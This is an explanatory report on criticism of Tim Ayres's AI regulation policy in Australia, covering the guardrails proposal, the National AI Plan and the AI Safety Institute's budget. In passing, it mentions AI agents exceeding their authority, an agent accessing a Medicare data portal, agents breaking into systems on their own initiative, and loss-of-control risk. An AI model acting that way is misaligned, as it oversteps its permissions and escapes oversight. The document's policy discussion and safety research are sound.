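# Criticism of Tim Ayres's approach to AI regulation in Australia

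## What Ayres inherited and what he was first asked to do, September 2024 to November 2025

Labor senator Tim Ayres became Australia's Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science in May 2025. His portfolio includes the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which leads federal policy on artificial intelligence. Critics mainly object to his decision to set aside plans for a single AI act covering the whole economy. Ayres has relied instead on existing law, including consumer, privacy and workplace statutes that apply whatever technology a company uses. He also set up an advisory AI Safety Institute inside his department. His critics wanted binding duties that apply before harm occurs. In November 2026 the government promised a regulator and such duties for companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Debate then turned to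 whether that was enough.

Much of the pressure has come from Australians for AI Safety, a campaign whose spokesperson, Greg Sadler, also runs the charity Good Ancestors. The campaign began with a letter, announced in *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), that asked Ayres's predecessor, Ed Husic, to recognise catastrophic risks from AI. The most persistent critics in parliament sit on the crossbench, which is made up of members outside both the government and the official opposition. They include David Shoebridge, a Greens senator for New South Wales and his party's digital rights spokesperson, and David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory. Sadler's main concern is what the next generation of models might make possible, while Shoebridge talks more often about banks, welfare payments, privacy and artists' work.

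### The guardrails proposal

Husic gave these critics a specific proposal to defend. In September 2024, he opened consultation on ten binding duties for high-risk AI, called the "mandatory guardrails" (Abbott, *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, 2024). A temporary group of outside experts led the work. It included the professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, and Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, an AI research body, according to the research centre ADM+S (*Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI*, 2024).

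In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources found that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many existing laws apply to businesses that use AI models but not to the companies that build them. Most take effect after someone has suffered harm, and they differ from sector to sector. The department also repeated the government's January 2024 conclusion that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm. Ayres's critics could later draw on this case against relying on existing laws, which his own department had published.

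The guardrails would have required organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for compliance;
2. run a risk management process;
3. secure their systems and control the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can oversee the system and step in;
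6. tell people when AI informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has produced the content they see;
7. give affected people a way to contest outcomes;
8. share information about data, models and risks along the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. assess their conformity with the other guardrails before release, and repeat the assessment periodically.

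The testing guardrail would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them adversarially for dangerous capabilities. The record-keeping guardrail would have made anyone training a state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities disclose the training run to the government.

The proposal defined "high-risk" in two ways. For systems with a known or foreseeable use, an organisation would weigh the possible damage to human rights, physical or mental health and safety, a person's legal position, groups and the collective rights of cultural groups, and the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then consider how severe and widespread the damage might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not. General-purpose models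 were treated separately because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them, but asked whether a threshold based on training computation would be better.

It then offered three legal routes:

- **Option 1** would write the guardrails into existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators know those laws, and the change could proceed step by step. But the department expected the gaps between sectors to get worse, and duties that apply before a product reaches the market could enter only those regimes that already allow them, such as the one for medicines and medical devices.
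- **Option 2** would put common definitions and guardrails into a framework law. These would bind nobody until parliament or a regulator had brought them into other legislation, and enforcement would stay with existing regulators and their existing penalties. Developers might still escape.
- **Option 3** was a new cross-economy AI act, with its own monitoring and enforcement regime under an independent AI regulator.

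Even the lightest of these routes would have made the guardrails law in some form. The choice in 2024 was where to put binding duties for AI and who should enforce them. Interest was considerable for a four-week consultation. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports 275 published submissions by mid-October.

### The Senate committee backs an act

The Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was running its own inquiry at the same time. Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired it, and Shoebridge was his deputy. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six public hearings, according to *Introduction and background* (2024), the first chapter of its report. Its *Final report* (2024), published that November, made thirteen recommendations, the first of which was that the government introduce dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation in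 line with Option 3.

The committee argued in the chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* that amending laws one at a time would produce siloed and inconsistent rules, and would leave some rights unprotected because they fell outside the sectors parliament had reformed. Because the technology changes quickly, parliament would also have to keep updating many statutes instead of one. The committee wanted the act to define high-risk uses by principle, with an open-ended list of examples that included general-purpose models. It responded to the complaint that compliance would be burdensome by saying that companies rich enough to build such models could afford to comply.

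The evidence the committee heard was more divided than its recommendation suggests. Large technology companies argued for adapting existing laws, but so did some witnesses with no commercial interest in the outcome. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that discrimination law already covers new technology, and that specific regulation should follow where AI has opened real gaps. The committee conceded that an act might duplicate existing rules, but judged that wider coverage and better coordination were worth the risk.

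Senator David Pocock supported all the recommendations but complained about the pace. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), he asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget. To support the case for the centre, he cited Sadler's evidence that the existing National AI Centre has a competing interest on safety because its job is to promote adoption. Sadler had recommended an institute modelled on Britain's, with the specific task of addressing frontier risks. Pocock also wanted a ban on AI in electoral material before the coming election.

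Writing for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge objected to the scope. He called it "a little disappointing" that the committee had not recommended an overarching strategy, and argued that the focus on high-risk AI left mainstream uses without adequate consideration. He proposed that government let machines decide without human intervention only where the people concerned would be better off, citing Robodebt, the automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. He also asked for guidance against unfair contracts in the creative industries and a plan for the environmental impact of data centres. He wanted the same statute as Sadler but for largely different reasons, and none of his four recommendations dealt with catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

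The Coalition, the Liberal–National opposition, disagreed on the main question. McGrath and Reynolds, in their *Dissenting report*, did not rule out an AI act but said economy-wide guardrails should "only be used as a last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close. They feared guardrails would hurt productivity when growth was already weak. They also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace". The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the final report.

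### The open letter of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, his first day as industry minister, Ayres received an open letter whose signatories asked for an Australian AI Safety Institute and an Australian AI act. The letter was also to go to Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology. *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), by Australians for AI Safety, describes the signatories as hundreds of AI experts, public figures and concerned citizens. They included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, and Terry Flew, a professor at the University of Sydney.

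The request for an institute was based on a commitment to "create or expand" such bodies, which Australia and other countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Australians for AI Safety (2024) had pointed to this commitment that August. Pocock was already worried that Husic was appointing temporary expert groups and not building anything lasting. By the campaign's count, every other signatory had met the commitment a year after the summit. The request for an act continued Husic's work on guardrails from where he had left it.

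The campaign had already made both demands in a public letter in March, ahead of the federal election. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, its organisers said they had tailored the demands to what Australian politics could realistically deliver. They also saw an opportunity in the possibility of a hung parliament, which forecasts put at about 40 per cent, because independents and small parties might then hold the balance of power. Labor instead won a clear majority in the lower house.

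The main argument put to Ayres was economic, that people would not use AI they did not trust and so adoption depended on safety. The campaign had compared AI with aviation in *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), and argued that Australians hesitate to use AI because the country has not built the frameworks that would give them confidence. In May it added figures from a KPMG study, which found that only a third of Australians trusted AI, 78 per cent wanted stronger regulation and half had experienced or witnessed harm from AI. Warnings about bioweapons and mass unemployment were less prominent, appearing in a Good Ancestors white paper that accompanied the letter.

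This was a shrewd argument to put to a government preoccupied with productivity, and Ayres's own department had argued in 2024 that guardrails would raise adoption. The KPMG figures show that Australians distrust AI and want more regulation, but not that they would use AI more if parliament passed an act. A government could accept the figures and still try to build trust by other means.

### "An Australian approach"

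Ayres soon received the opposite advice, also on productivity grounds. On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent research and advisory body, released an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The commission expected AI to add more than 2.3 per cent to multifactor productivity over a decade, or about 4.3 per cent to labour productivity, and feared poorly designed regulation would put those gains at risk. Pollock (2025), in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*, quoted its central recommendation that governments should use existing laws to minimise harm and introduce "technology-specific regulations as a last resort". The Coalition senators had also used the phrase "last resort" nine months earlier.

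The commission also advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until a review had established whether AI needed its own rules, as the lawyer Sophie Dawson (2025) noted. That went well beyond Option 1, which would have written the guardrails into existing statutes. The commission kept to the "last resort" principle in its final report of 19 December, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*.

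Shoebridge replied within a day in an Australian Greens release, *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025). He accused the commission of relying on over-optimistic financial projections and called for a stand-alone act with an AI Safety Commission to regulate emerging risks. He overstated the contrast when he claimed that Australia was becoming a "wild west" while Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom built proper laws. The European Union had its act, but Canada's bill had lapsed that January and the British government had yet to introduce one.

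The Gradient Institute (2025) raised a more searching objection in September. Simpson-Young, from the institute, had served on Husic's expert group. The institute accepted that the commission's method can work well for traditional technologies, including some forms of AI, but argued that it suits advanced AI poorly because advanced AI's capabilities develop unpredictably and a single model can serve almost any purpose. The same difficulty had led the department to treat general-purpose models separately in 2024. A regulator that waits for a specific harm to reveal a gap in the law has to assume that the harm will be small enough to learn from.

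Ayres showed his direction at a technology conference on 18 August. Startup Daily reported in *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) that he and his department had begun work on lighter rules that relied largely on existing law, and that Labor MPs were split. Ayres told the conference that the government would take its time and develop "an Australian approach" suited to the country's conditions, capabilities and interests. Regulation, he said, "requires precision and the capacity to meet individual harms". He did not announce the end of the guardrails, but a preference for precision against individual harms is hard to reconcile with a general statute. He made a fuller case for existing laws in December.

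Shoebridge had spoken at the same event the day before. He called the retreat "reckless" and "incredibly dangerous", and said it was shameful that the government had dropped Husic's project. *Greens Senator on why the age ban will be an 'open wound'* (Mitchell, 2025) reports his argument that someone should make sure AI is safe for the purpose before banks use it to decide who gets a loan or a government uses it to decide who gets a welfare payment. Ayres declined to answer him directly. Husic, by then on the backbench, was still calling for an act and had said in June that he feared Australia would go without "something that is solid and uniform". There were doubts about legislation in industry too. Dave Lemphers, who runs the Australian AI company Maincode, predicted that any law would be either too broad to apply or too narrow to affect his business.

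In November 2025 Ayres (2025) announced the AI Safety Institute and said that protection from AI's potential harms would be a key pillar of a National AI Plan due before the end of the year. Six months after writing to him, the signatories had been promised an institute but had to wait for the plan to get an answer on the act.

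## The National AI Plan and the dispute over a dedicated AI act, December 2025 to June 2026

On 2 December 2025 Ayres and Charlton released the National AI Plan, under which there would be no AI act. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, keeps existing laws as the basis for controlling AI and leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. Regulators are to report gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute, and the government will update particular laws where it sees a need. Businesses got six voluntary practices in place of the mandatory guardrails. The government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if AI needed more regulation.

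### Ayres's case for existing laws

On launch day, Ayres defended the decision to reporters in Parramatta, at the Lowy Institute (a foreign policy think tank in Sydney) and on the ABC's current affairs programme 7.30. He argued first that AI companies already have laws to obey. In *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, he listed privacy, intellectual property, workplace safety and consumer law, and said that they "apply to AI right now". A shop that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the words. The Treasury had reviewed that law and found it protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of traditional goods, with a few minor points to clarify.

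Ayres wanted ministers to fix existing laws where they fell short. In August 2024 the government had amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual images without consent covers AI-made images. It was now working on "nudify" apps and reviewing the use of AI in health care. Parliament can pass such amendments while a general act is still in consultation, and the people who enforce them already know the field.

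He also worried that a catch-all act could blur responsibility, and said it risked "doubling up on rules" and weakening the agencies that already had the job. In the Australian Government's *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*, he told reporters he wanted "a very clear line of sight" on what each agency must do. If a medical chatbot harms a patient, the medicines regulator should not be able to pass the problem to an AI regulator.

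Ayres also argued that AI was changing too fast for a "set and forget" law to be safe. The institute would test new models and advise ministers, so that the rules could change with the technology. In the Australian Government's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, he called this "the safest option for Australia" and promised more powers to any agency that needed them. Ferguson pointed out that the government used to think otherwise. Ayres replied that it had worked through a process and watched what other governments did, but he named no evidence that had changed its position.

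Several academics agreed with Ayres in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025). Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought that building on existing frameworks would help avoid gaps and overlaps. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist at the University of Adelaide, had found that strengthening existing systems is often the quickest way to protect people. Javaan Chahl of the University of South Australia argued that a definition of AI precise enough for a court is almost bound to catch ordinary software. This is a serious problem for an act covering the whole economy, but it matters less for duties on frontier developers, because a law could define those developers by the computing power they use in training, as Ayres's department had suggested in 2024.

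The "set and forget" argument is weaker, because Ayres was arguing against a more rigid law than two of his critics had proposed. The Senate committee had wanted an act that defined high-risk uses by principle, and Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* asked for flexible regulations under an act.

The Coalition welcomed the decision not to introduce a dedicated AI act. In *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) said such an act would have held back productivity. But they attacked the plan for giving unions a say in workplace AI and for leaving out the analysis of regulatory gaps that the Treasurer had promised in August.

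### The objections

Shoebridge responded most angrily. According to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*, he said the plan "betrays us all" by abandoning the guardrails "under the guise of a delay", and that it put corporate profits before community rights. He called the institute a "toothless tiger" and compared it with the National Anti-Corruption Commission, another body he thought had promised much and done little. He also objected that Labor wanted to feed more Australian data into AI systems before fixing privacy law.

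Reporters put another of his concerns to Ayres, that AI algorithms were driving extremism. Ayres answered that the institute would work with police, intelligence agencies and the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online harms, and that the government had already cracked down on deepfake pornography. Asked what would trigger an intervention, he said agencies would monitor developments and the government would "crack down hard when it's required", but he gave no threshold. Shoebridge's claim about motive is hard to establish, since the Productivity Commission had recommended much the same course on economic grounds. His criticism of the reversal is better supported, because the government had concluded in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough and Ayres did not explain why they now were.

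Critics also raised a more technical objection about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, observed in the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) that agents can move money, make bookings and deal with other systems without checking back with the user. Relying on existing laws, she said, was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". Ayres's general answer was that the law applies whatever the technology. That answer works when a bank or an employer deploys the agent and can be held responsible for it, but it works less well when an agent breaks into a computer system on its own initiative, because criminal law usually requires that a person intended the act. The problem soon arose in practice. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links the government's change of course in November 2026 to an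 AI agent that had accessed a Medicare data portal.

Armin Chitizadeh, a computer scientist at the same university, called the plan a promising first step but warned that many people in AI build first and fix later, and that systems this complex may be impossible to make safe afterwards. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) made a similar case, citing existing harms such as biased health systems and chatbots that encourage suicide. The group wanted separate AI legislation, and regulators with the money and powers to step in before serious harm occurs. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, said Australia had taken the same light-touch approach to privacy in 2000, and he considered the result an abject failure. The group's *EFA condemns Government's opportunity first AI plan* called for a framework modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

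Ayres responded to this group by pointing to the institute, which would find risks early. But when Ferguson pressed him on whether it would have its own powers, he said that "right now it's going to advise" and that regulators would act. Early warning helps only if a regulator can act on it before a product reaches the public, and no regulator had that power over general-purpose models.

Nicholas Davis, co-director of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, said in AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* that the plan "uses all the right language". Through the institute, he urged the government to move quickly from commitment to action, above all on privacy reform. His co-director Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, asked how the government would support the regulators it was relying on. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney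 told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but thought this unlikely to happen. The Treasury had consulted in 2024 on new competition rules for digital platforms and had not even published the submissions.

This objection was the hardest for Ayres to dismiss because it is consistent with his method. Closing gaps one at a time requires the government to keep closing them. He had promised that agencies would get the powers they needed, but had not said when.

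The ADM+S Centre complained that there was too little in the plan to deliver. At the launch, ADM+S researchers had said that dropping the guardrails was out of step with public opinion. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* that it is difficult to work out who is liable when an AI system causes harm, because these systems act semi-autonomously and are hard to explain. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer, discrimination or administrative law. At least 21 federal and state policies covered the use of AI in government alone. Being told that "laws apply now" does little to help a business that cannot find out how they apply.

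Bello y Villarino and Fraser's headline understates the safety chapter, which lists work on consumer law, online safety, copyright, medical devices and national security, though much of that work consists of reviews and consultations. They conceded that Britain and the United States had no comprehensive AI law and that Europe was struggling to implement its rules on high-risk uses. They argued that Australia, as a minor AI power, had limited influence over the industry anyway. They most wanted predictability, which the government was not providing, having dropped its own guardrails proposal.

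### What the frontier-risk campaign wanted

A week before the plan came out, Australians for AI Safety called the new AI Safety Institute a "great start" in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), and warned that its success would depend on leadership and a focused mission. In the plan, the government rejected the campaign's other demand, an act that put duties on developers.

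In August 2025, Sadler and colleagues at Good Ancestors asked 64 experts to judge five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download, access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. Depending on the threat, between 78 and 93 per cent rated the government's measures inadequate. The experts' top priority was models that help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives their estimate as a 40 to 50 per cent chance of at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and 10 to 20 per cent for loss of control. "Moderate" meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs, which is a low bar for a national threat. The results are opinions from a survey run by advocates of an AI act. They show that many specialists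 were worried, but they cannot establish how likely the harm is.

In *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Australians for AI Safety accepted part of Ayres's approach. It agreed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft, but complained that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models. Sadler said that making Australian businesses responsible for hidden flaws in a developer's model was like telling drivers to install their own airbags.

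The campaign wanted an act that would make developers assess their models and add adequate safeguards before release. In April 2026, Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* proposed requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework, along with each model's capabilities, limits and test results. It also recommended that the government collect reports of AI failures and near misses, as it does for aircraft, starting with voluntary reports if necessary. Ayres's institute could test models and share what it learned, but the plan did not require developers to supply any of this information.

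### A test case: an overseas model that helps an attacker

Suppose a company abroad releases a general-purpose model that can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. The company does not intend any crime, but a stranger uses the model to break into an Australian firm and steal its customers' records. The main laws would apply as follows.

| Law | Before release | After the attack |
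|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | The developer must not mislead Australian customers about the model. No mandatory product safety standard covers AI models. | Customers can seek remedies for a faulty product. The hacked firm may never have been a customer. |
| Criminal law | Releasing a capable model is no offence without criminal intent. | Police can charge the attacker, if they can find one within reach. |
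| Privacy law | The Australian firm must take reasonable steps to secure the records it holds. | The firm must notify people of a serious breach, and the privacy regulator can investigate the firm. |
| Critical infrastructure law | Operators of essential services must manage material risks, including risks from suppliers. | Operators must report serious cyber incidents. |
| Online safety law | Enforceable codes deal with harmful material such as child abuse images. They do not deal with hacking ability. | The eSafety Commissioner can act on harmful material, which is not the problem here. |
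| Negligence | No regulator checks the model in advance. | The firm can sue, but must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused the loss. |

Medical device law requires approval before sale, but only for products with a medical purpose. Workplace safety law imposes duties mainly on employers, and copyright law is irrelevant to this kind of attack.

Ayres was right that Australian law would apply to the case. But most of the duties that apply early fall on the people who might be attacked, and the developer's main duty before release is to be honest with its customers. This is consistent with Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), which claims that no regulation requires anyone to assess a model for dangerous capabilities or forbids the release of a model that has them. Changes to the critical infrastructure law, under consultation in April 2026, would let a minister restrict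 a risky supplier across a whole sector. Good Ancestors supported this change but pointed out that the minister would first need to know about the risk.

The abandoned guardrails would have applied to the developer earlier, by requiring tests before release. Even then, Australia might struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no Australian business, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Good Ancestors cites research in which models complied with fewer than about 5 per cent of dangerous requests with their safeguards on and about 95 per cent with them removed.

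A real case came close to this one in 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, considered Claude Mythos Preview too risky for public release because of how well it could find security weaknesses, and gave it only to selected organisations. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), on the independent MP's website, reports that the Australian government gained access in June. Anthropic restricted the model by choice, and no general Australian duty would have required a less careful developer to do the same.

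### The April 2026 response and the June demands

In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the government addressed the recommendation for an act together with eleven others, without saying whether it accepted or rejected any of them. It agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", then repeated the plan's position that established laws would remain the foundation. It also said the institute "will not be a regulator".

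The response shows how far the government had progressed in fixing laws one at a time. Four months after the launch, the modernised Privacy Act was still in development. The government had committed to restricting nudify apps and to a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to prevent a range of online harms, but had not yet legislated either. Four months is not long for law reform, but Nicholls's doubts looked reasonable. Shoebridge could point to more progress on automated decisions in government, where the Attorney-General's Department was developing a legal framework with safeguards and transparency requirements after the Robodebt inquiry.

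The government said it was monitoring developments in frontier risk and would consider where it needed to act. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, accused the government of ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI and moving far too slowly to keep up with the field.

In June 2026 the crossbench was also pressing the government on two issues largely unrelated to frontier risk, which a law requiring developers to test frontier models would not settle. Pocock raised copyright, and Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator for South Australia, raised data centres. On copyright, Ayres had promised not to weaken the law, and the government had ruled out an exception that would let AI companies mine text and data without permission. It was still consulting on licensing, the status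 of AI-generated work and a cheaper way for artists to enforce their rights. On data centres, Ayres wanted investors to bring their own energy supply, but the government was developing only voluntary principles with the states. Sean Arisian of La Trobe University had told the Science Media Centre that data centres could need 250 megalitres of Sydney's water a day by 2035, increasing total demand by nearly a fifth, and that the plan set no binding water targets.

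## Whether the AI Safety Institute has enough money and power

Ayres met only one demand in the May 2025 open letter, the creation of the AI Safety Institute. Campaigners welcomed it, but because he had ruled out an AI act, they needed the institute to do more than they had first asked.

### What Ayres announced

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) said the institute would assess new AI capabilities, share what it learned across government, publish research and advise where laws needed updating. At the press conference, Ayres said it would also test and monitor models, and promised that it would be "funded to do its job properly" (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). He expected it to be running early in 2026.

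Enforcement stayed with existing agencies, though the announcement was ambiguous about this. Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a regulator's work. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed it as a first step towards making AI models, including foreign ones, follow Australian law. In May 2026 Charlton said the institute would identify upcoming risks and assign them to the responsible regulators.

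The institute also replaced a planned advisory body of outside experts, which the government had announced in 2024 and then scrapped. Startup Daily reported in December that the institute would have its own technical staff but no formal standing role for outsiders. Alex Hawke, the Coalition's industry spokesperson, called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business.

Information Age reported the first reactions. Sadler hoped for a "world-leading" institute that would give Australia the expertise to understand advanced AI and help prevent serious risks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had said that Australia "desperately" needed such a body, and responded "Bravo!" Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted a leader focused on frontier safety who had credibility in Silicon Valley and could negotiate with AI companies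 for access. Alexander Saeri, also a researcher there, wanted a mission centred on frontier risks and enough money for both staff and the computing power needed to probe frontier systems.

### The Senate estimates hearing of 2 June 2026

The government did not announce who would lead the institute. In May, two unnamed sources told ABC News (2026) that Kate Conroy had started as its first general manager earlier that month, and the department then confirmed her appointment. According to ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy*, she has a doctorate in philosophy, leads work on responsible AI as an air force reservist and was chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems.

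CW, the reporter who broke the story, thought Conroy well qualified, but also argued in the newsletter *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that choosing her over someone from industry or with deep technical expertise showed what the government wanted from the role. Conroy's defence work is relevant to judging whether autonomous systems are safe, though it is not the Silicon Valley experience that Noetel had in mind. The department's job advertisement, *General Manager, AI Safety Institute*, had listed the post at Band 1, the lowest of the three senior executive ranks in the Australian public service.

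David Pocock raised the appointment and the budget on Tuesday 2 June 2026 at Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question ministers and officials about spending. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) lists both Pocock and Ayres as present for the industry portfolio that day. According to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report for the news agency AAP, Pocock asked why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment and why the institute would get so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. He told Ayres that the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and on their concerns about democracy, society and jobs.

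Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute was only one element of the National AI Plan. He said more staff were coming and the institute would "get stronger and better over time". It would stay in the department and give advice, much as the British and Canadian institutes sit inside theirs. None of the replies that Dudley-Nicholson reported explained the silence about Conroy.

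On the day Pocock questioned its budget, Charlton announced in his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that the institute was "operational as of today". Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* dates the speech to 2 June. The institute opened some months later than Ayres had first suggested.

### How the budget compares

Dudley-Nicholson gave the Australian budget as $29.9 million over four years, compared with $120 million a year in the United Kingdom and $50 million over five years in Canada. She did not state the currencies. Britain budgets in pounds, so the British figure must have been converted, presumably into Australian dollars. The Canadian figure matches the Canadian government's 2024 announcement in Canadian dollars, so it is probably unconverted, but this matters little because the Canadian and Australian dollars have recently been worth about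 the same. The table uses rounded populations of 28 million for Australia, 41.5 million for Canada and 70 million for the United Kingdom.

| Country | Reported funding | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | $7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 24 cents |
| United Kingdom | $120 million a year | $120 million | $1.71 |

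Britain spends 16 times as much as Australia in total and more than six times as much per resident. Canada spends about a third more than Australia in total, but about the same per resident. Pocock was right about Britain, but his comparison with Canada shows only that two middle-sized countries have chosen similar levels of funding.

In its *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026), the department budgeted $3.6 million for the institute in 2025–26, $10.5 million in 2026–27, $7.8 million in 2027–28 and $8.0 million in 2028–29. The first amount is a poor basis for comparison because the government funded the institute in its December budget update, almost halfway through the financial year. The amount for 2026–27 is slightly more than Canada's yearly average.

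After that its budget falls by about a quarter. A table that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources prepared for senators lists ongoing funding of $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Some of the 2026–27 money may be for one-off costs such as computer systems. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Ayres's assurance that the institute would keep getting stronger. Unless the government adds money, the institute will have to get stronger through experience and partnerships.

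Spending per resident is also a generous measure for a small country, because testing a frontier model takes much the same specialists and computing power in Australia as in Britain. If each employee cost $200,000 a year with overheads, $7.9 million would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for the computing that Saeri had asked for. But Australia does not have to repeat every British test. In May 2026 it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks, and a small institute can gain a lot from such agreements if its staff know enough to use what they receive.

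In April 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney proposed giving the institute up to $100 million a year, in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. She called this a rounding error in a $735 billion budget, and presented it as a way to lead a growing industry as well as to manage risk. Australia would then spend about twice as much per resident as Britain. Good Ancestors had surveyed 139 AI safety professionals in January, and 77 per cent recommended a minimum operating budget of $25 million, according to Failure First. If that figure is annual, it is about three times the institute's ongoing funding. The respondents work in AI safety, so they have an interest in larger budgets but also know what the work costs.

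### What the institute has done

Charlton described the institute's work more fully in a July 2026 speech at the University of Sydney, published as *AI Safety Forum*. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served on Husic's expert group, called the speech the most detailed public account so far. But Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, also asked whether the institute would be enough and wanted more ambition.

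Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He gave no headcount, but said the team included people who had worked at Britain's institute and at Google DeepMind, and that Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as its safety science research lead. These hires partly answer the doubts about technical expertise. But the timetable had probably slipped. In a November 2025 brief to Ayres, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the department had expected in-house testing of frontier AI to be running by 30 April, a month before the institute opened.

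Two research projects were also under way. In one, staff worked with the Gradient Institute to study what happens when AI agents from many organisations interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where the roads can jam even when every driver follows the rules. Each agent might behave as intended while a false or malicious instruction spreads from one to the next, and no single organisation would see the whole system. The project aimed to produce a framework for recognising such risks. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint ministerial release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues that July, described the project as finalised.

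CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. The project is about alignment, which means making sure AI systems do what people intend. The researchers are looking for ways humans can oversee and verify capable systems at scale, and Charlton expected results later in 2026.

Australia has also joined other countries in testing exercises through an international network of AI safety institutes. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists work on how models behave in different languages and on whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. It also lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, as a technical partner.

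The institute has done a reasonable amount for a new body with a small budget, and much of its work concerns the frontier risks that Sadler's campaign had wanted it to study. It is harder to judge what its testing has achieved, because neither Charlton nor the joint release named a model it had tested or reported what the tests found. Britain's AI Security Institute has published such results, including a finding that two leading Chinese open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But Britain's institute has been running since 2023, so the comparison will be fairer in a year or two.

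### Independence from the department

Some critics would have objected to Ayres placing the institute inside his department even if he had given it a larger budget. Chaney (2025) argued that it must be both well-resourced and independent. Ayres told the June hearing that he had "no apprehensions" about his department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice".

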